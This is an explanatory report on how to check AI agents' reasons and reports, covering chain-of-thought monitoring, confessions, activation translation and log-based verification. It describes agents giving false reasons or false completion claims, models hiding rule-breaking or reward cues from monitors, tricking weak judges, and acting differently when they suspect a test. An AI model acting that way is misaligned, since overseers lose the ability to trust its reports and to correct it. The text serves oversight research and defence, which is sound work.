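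The difference between the studies may come from their tasks, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient's profile is a short list of features, and the model only has to say which ones mattered. Karvonen and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour, which could be caused by a small detail such as a variable's name. An agent's session is probably more like these cases, because the cause of an action could be anywhere in a long series of tool replies. Neither study tested explanations of long agent sessions.

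An explanation can help people predict an agent's actions without naming the real cause. Suppose the agent skips the review whenever the list has more than 300 accounts, but says it skips reviews when it is short of time. Long lists and time pressure often go together, so the manager could make fairly good predictions from the wrong reason. The predictions would be wrong when the agent had a long list and plenty of time.

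### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A common reply to the hint tests is that they use tasks the model can do without writing out any steps. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. It can copy an answer from a hint within that limit, but a long calculation requires intermediate results, which the model writes down and later reads back. If a task is too hard to do without writing out steps, the chain of thought has to contain some of the work. It will be informative as long as the words have their ordinary meaning, even if it leaves out other influences on the answer.

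According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning helps a model reach a highly rewarded answer. If developers don't also penalise the content of that reasoning, training puts little pressure on the model to make it look good.

OpenAI tested how much a second model, the monitor, could learn from this reasoning. In some tests, the monitor had to work out why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, it had to identify which steps the model had taken to solve a problem with only a few possible solutions, or whether the model had cheated. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally more informative. Monitors did much worse on one test, which looked for signs that the model was trying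 to please the user.

OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint or done anything "sketchy". The reasoning that models wrote before answering gave the monitor more information than the answers alone. The shop's manager should therefore read the agent's reply and, if the harness makes it available, its reasoning about why it skipped the review.

The difficulty argument is weaker for an agent's simple decisions. A fault in a complicated database script may leave traces in the reasoning because the agent had to work the script out. But deciding not to read a list takes no calculation, so the agent could make that decision without writing anything about it. Some of the choices that matter most to the manager are simple ones like this.

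### Models that need to write less

The reply also depends on which tasks are too hard for models to do without writing out their reasoning, and this changes as models improve. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called the ability to monitor written reasoning a "fragile opportunity".

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported on what makes models' written reasoning less informative. Models got better at reasoning without writing as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and some changes to their internal design had the same effect. Later stages of training could give them more control over what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI cautions that these two abilities are imperfect measures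 of how easy a model is to monitor, but says that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December from pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

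AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without writing out their work. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests solved would take the student about 6 minutes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

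Written reasoning can still be useful for longer and harder jobs. But a short or innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence when a model can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing anything down.

### Training models to confess

One response is to train models to be more truthful about their faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method. After its main answer, the model writes a separate "confession" reporting any instructions it broke or unintended shortcuts it took.

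The model earns a reward for an honest confession, and the confession doesn't affect its reward for the main task. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where wrongdoers could collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. Suppose the shop's agent earns 1 point if the task looks finished and 1 point if its confession is honest, and the task grader can't detect whether the agent reviewed the list.

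| What the agent does | Task reward | Confession reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the list and reports no fault | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Skips the review and confesses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Skips the review and denies it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent skips the review, it earns more reward by confessing than by denying it, but skipping the review and confessing earns as much as doing the review. This explains why OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose misconduct, not to prevent it. The scheme also requires a grader that can recognise an honest confession.

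In OpenAI's stress tests, models broke a rule and hid it in 4.4% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. If that figure is a share of all runs, the proportion of violations the models hid depends on how often they broke rules. It would be about 9% if they broke a rule in half of the runs, and 44% if they did so in a tenth of them.

Another result more directly supports rewarding answers and confessions separately. During training, a model learned to trick a weak judge with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. The Decoder reports that models often confessed because telling the truth took less effort.

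A confession can only be as accurate as the model's information, so an agent misled by a faulty summary of its session may honestly report that it broke no rules. Confessions also concern whether the model broke an instruction, so even after a correct one, the manager may not know why the agent skipped the review.

### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to translate a model's activations, which are its internal numbers, into ordinary language instead of asking the model for its reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this.

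The method uses two further copies of the model. The first, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text. The second, *R*, receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

A text that leaves out important information should lead to a poor reconstruction of the activations. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation, so the texts still left out a good deal of information.

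The error formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries and then penalised *V* for moving too far from its earlier style. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the texts' ordinary meaning.

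One experiment tested whether these texts can reveal a cause that the model doesn't mention. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed that it would earn a reward for an even one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the translated text. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, used *R* to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random change of the same kind. The text had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, although the researchers call this a toy setting and say the model's behaviour in it was brittle.

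The method has also helped explain a false report by Opus 4.6. The model had to use a software tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The translations referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, which the researchers interpret as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate method that traces influences inside the model also showed that it relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's reply.

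Sometimes the unstated factor is the agent's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The translations showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never wrote about it. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%. Good behaviour in a deletion test may therefore not reliably predict what the agent will do with a live database.

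The translations can be wrong. One described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a source that wasn't in it. Such false details were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred in the translations of neighbouring words were more reliable than those that didn't. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

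Even with these translations, an automated investigator found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model only 12 to 15% of the time. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it produces hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates. By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

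## How can forecasts and reports be checked?

The shop's manager can find out much of what a deletion will do, and later what it did, without relying on the agent's reasons or reports. Engineers already use most of these methods to guard against human mistakes.

### Before the deletion

The easiest check is a preview. Before deleting anything, the agent runs a search with the filter it plans to use for the deletion, and the database returns the 412 matching accounts. The manager can then look for customers who shouldn't be on the list. Gemini sometimes altered the filter in the MongoDB tests, so it is safer to have software build the search and delete commands from one filter.

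The preview doesn't show the orders that the database might delete along with the accounts, and it can go out of date. Suppose the manager approves the list after an hour, and a customer on it has logged in meanwhile. Deleting the listed accounts would remove an active customer's account. Running the filter again would spare that customer, but it might delete accounts the manager never saw because they have only just passed the one-year mark. A single command that deletes only accounts that are on the approved list and still match the filter avoids both problems.

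*EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on changes like this. In one group of cases, a policy limit changes after the agent reads it but before the agent approves an amount. A 108-line script can detect a mistake by using the access log and data snapshots to compare the approved amount with the limit in force at the time.

Running the deletion on a copy of the database shows more than a preview does. Software compares the copy before and after and lists every difference, including any orders that disappeared. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, propose something similar for a command line that accepts instructions in plain English. Their design runs each command in a sandbox, which limits what the command can affect, then lists every file or folder the command added, deleted or modified in an *effect summary*. The summary comes from the stored file changes, so it doesn't depend on the agent's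 understanding of what it did.

A sandbox can hold all the changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, but other programs can't see the changes until then, and the user can't undo them afterward. Gyawali and colleagues prefer to let the command change the real files while the sandbox keeps the old versions. The user can then work with the results as normal and still undo the command much later. They compare discarding the old versions to emptying a recycle bin. Their system, NaSh, is a design, so no one has measured how many mistakes it would catch.

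Outside services are a problem for any such test. Suppose that deleting an account makes the shop's software email the customer. A copy that is still connected to the email service would send real messages, and a disconnected copy might not show that the deletion triggers an email. NaSh blocks calls to outside services unless the user allows them, because it can't easily contain or undo their effects. A test on a copy can also miss later effects. For example, it may not show that the nightly job will cancel a missing customer's subscription unless someone runs that job on the copy too.

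A third option is to make the deletion recoverable. The agent marks the 412 accounts as deleted, the shop's software hides them, and a scheduled job erases them after 30 days. This gives people time to notice a mistake that nobody predicted, as Railway's 48-hour delay does. But marking an account does not trigger the database's rule for deleted rows, so the orders might disappear only when the scheduled job runs, when it is too late to recover them.

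Undoing a change can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, edited small text files, had a second writer change them, and then tried to reverse the first edit. Restoring the saved original erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a similar test with a SQLite database, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original would have suggested that the recovery had worked.

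### Declaring what a tool does

A tool's developer can also declare what kind of effect the tool has. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, provides four optional annotations for this. The table shows what each one means and what a program should assume if it is missing. The last column shows the values for a tool that deletes a user account, an example from the documentation for the web framework Nuxt.

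| Annotation | Meaning | If missing | Account-deletion tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | Yes | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Yes |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems | Yes | No |

The program that runs the agent can use these annotations to decide when to involve the user. It might run a read-only search immediately but ask for confirmation before a deletion. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, this is the most common use of annotations, but many tools lack them and programs differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

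The annotations are advisory, because a developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of developer documentation, says programs should never base decisions on annotations from an untrusted source. Even an annotation written in good faith can be wrong for a particular system. For example, the "No" for open-world is misleading if the shop's software emails customers when it deletes their accounts.

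Labels like these made no measurable difference to agents' behaviour in CAREFUL-BENCH. The same researchers, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried training small models to take effects into account. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars and similar work, and gave each tool one of four effects:

- *pure*: the tool only calculates something, such as the date of next Friday
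- *read*: it looks at data without changing it
- *write*: it makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting
- *destructive*: it does something that nobody can take back, such as sending an email that people will read

With these declarations, software can replay an agent's tool calls and check its conduct without using a model as a judge. The agent passes if it got the user's confirmation for every destructive action, read the relevant data before changing it, and never repeated a change that would have a further effect the second time.

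Training raised Qwen3-4B's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of tasks, and from 52% to 81% on new kinds with extra, irrelevant tools available. In an online shop whose tools the model had never seen, success rose from 74% to 83%. But asking for confirmation carried over only partly to new tools, because the model had learned to associate it with particular tool names. Adding the declared effects to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. A program that requires confirmation for every tool marked destructive would be more dependable than a trained habit, if the tools are marked correctly.

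### How reversible is an action?

The "destructive" annotation doesn't distinguish a deletion the manager can undo in a minute from a permanent one. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed five *reversibility classes*, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for actions such as sending information to outsiders. An R1 action can be undone exactly, while undoing an R2 action can leave a limited difference that the user accepts. If only the MCP annotations are available, a destructive change inside a closed system counts as R3. Any unrecognised tool counts as R4.

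Exact restoration requires that somebody has a complete record of the earlier state, that the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In the PocketOS case, a complete record existed, but only Railway could use it to restore the earlier state. If the shop's customers have already received emails about their deleted accounts, the deletion isn't R1 even with a perfect backup.

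The class also depends on how the shop uses the tool. Deleting accounts could count as R1 if software confirms before the call that it has saved all the affected data. If the save fails, the stricter class applies.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and compared 481 of them with the classes that MCP annotations would imply. The classifications differed for 118 tools. For 20 tools, Waghmare and Sufi's classification required the user's approval but the annotations did not. Neither set of labels is a reliable standard. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched the original classification, and most of the others were stricter.

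The finer scale did not reduce interruptions either. On 1,209 recordings of harmless sessions, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Asking before every change would have meant 1,895 requests.

### Linking claims to the log

Once the agent has finished, its report can be checked one claim at a time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and each claim about an outcome to the call that verified it. One agent in their data reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but its last command had only checked their status.

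In the shop's report, the claim "I deleted 412 accounts" can link to the delete command and the database's reply. The claim "No other data changed" needs a link to a before-and-after comparison of the database. If the log contains no such comparison, software can mark the claim as unverified before the manager reads it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) arranges these links in a graph, so that a reviewer can trace a claim to the actions, files and checks behind it.

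Software can verify some links between a report and its evidence without using a model. *TRACER* (2026) requires an agent to attach an exact quotation from a tool's output to every sentence, and software can compare the quotation with the output character by character. This rules out invented quotations, but a real quotation may not support the sentence it is attached to.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the surrounding software signs a receipt for every tool call, using a key the model can't access. The receipt records details like the number of results. If the agent cites a call that never happened, or reports 412 results when the receipt shows 400, the software can detect the error. In tests on 1,800 artificial examples, the system caught 91% of the inserted errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct reports, and took about 12 milliseconds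 per report. It was less accurate (82%) when an agent presented a guess as a fact, partly because this check relies on the model to label its own guesses.

### A working claim checker

Many claims require some interpretation. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system called Sauron that checks a finished job against a list of requirements. It works in four steps:

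1. A model searches the action log and the final state for evidence, retrieving only small portions at a time.
2. It proposes findings and gives the exact location of the evidence for each.
3. Software retrieves the evidence. It compares exact values directly and sends findings that need interpretation to a separate model, which sees only the finding and the cited evidence.
4. Sauron accepts a requirement as met only if the verified findings support it.

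In one example, an assistant had to update a spending report. The saved report listed Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Sauron needed both the final state and the log to find the mismatch.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant. People had judged whether the agent met each of 2,586 requirements. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron identified the unmet requirements with an F1 of 0.96, for about $3 per session. Its results differed from the human judgments on 65 requirements, usually because it applied the wording more strictly.

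In another test, the researchers inserted faults into recorded sessions, such as a change that silently failed. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of matching sessions without faults. Two other checkers detected 74% and 84% when given the full log, so access to the log alone was not enough to match Sauron. On a smaller set of requirements, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when it could see only the final state instead of the log.

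Finding problems that aren't on a list is harder. Given recordings of real agent errors in 21 categories, Sauron identified the right categories with an F1 of 0.53 on general tasks and 0.68 on coding tasks. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to identify decisions that a user would want to check, such as a cleanup that deletes data the user meant to keep. The models read real coding sessions up to the point where the developer objected. None scored above 0.52 out of 1 at identifying the decision that prompted the objection.

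A log may also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that records kept only by the party under review can't rule out actions that party omitted. If an agent sends two messages with approval and one without, a log that omits the unapproved message looks compliant. The harness's log is independent of the model, but it may record a script as one call even if the script deletes data in several places. The database server's log would show each deletion.

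### What human reviewers catch

The manager could read the log instead, but people miss a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants found the record of actions long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

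The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

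For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of actions. Participants used either this interface or the ordinary one to judge whether the agent's answers were correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary record | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
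| Time taken when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The checklist helped people find errors faster but made little difference to accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident when they used the checklist. With only 12 participants, these differences are uncertain. The checklist's design may explain some of the misplaced confidence, because it showed a green tick whenever a requirement was met according to the agent's own record, even if that record was wrong. Ticks based on independent checks might work better, but the study did not test this.

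### Comparing the checks

| Check | Main cost | What it covers | Does it rely on the agent's word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | One query | Records the filter selects at that moment | No, if software runs the query and shows the result |
| Run on a copy | An up-to-date copy and time to compare it | Changes inside the copied system | No |
| Recoverable deletion | Storage for the old data | Mistakes someone notices before the final erasure | No |
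| Declared effects | Labelling tools and answering approval requests | The general kind of effect | No, but it relies on whoever labelled the tool |
| Claim checking | About $3 per session for Sauron | Listed requirements with evidence in the log or final state | Mostly not, though models judge some of the evidence |
| Human review | About four minutes per answer in the third study | Anything the reviewer notices | Often, if the display repeats the agent's account |

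Checks before the deletion matter most if it is irreversible, because a claim checker that finds missing orders afterwards can't restore them. By the rule for deciding when to run a check, a preview is almost always worthwhile, and a full copy makes sense when the possible loss is large. For the 412 accounts, the shop could preview the list, count the linked orders, and hide the accounts for 30 days before erasing them. Software can do all of this and compare the results with the agent's report. The manager's few minutes are better used on a question software can't settle, such as whether a customer who shops only through the mobile app counts as inactive.
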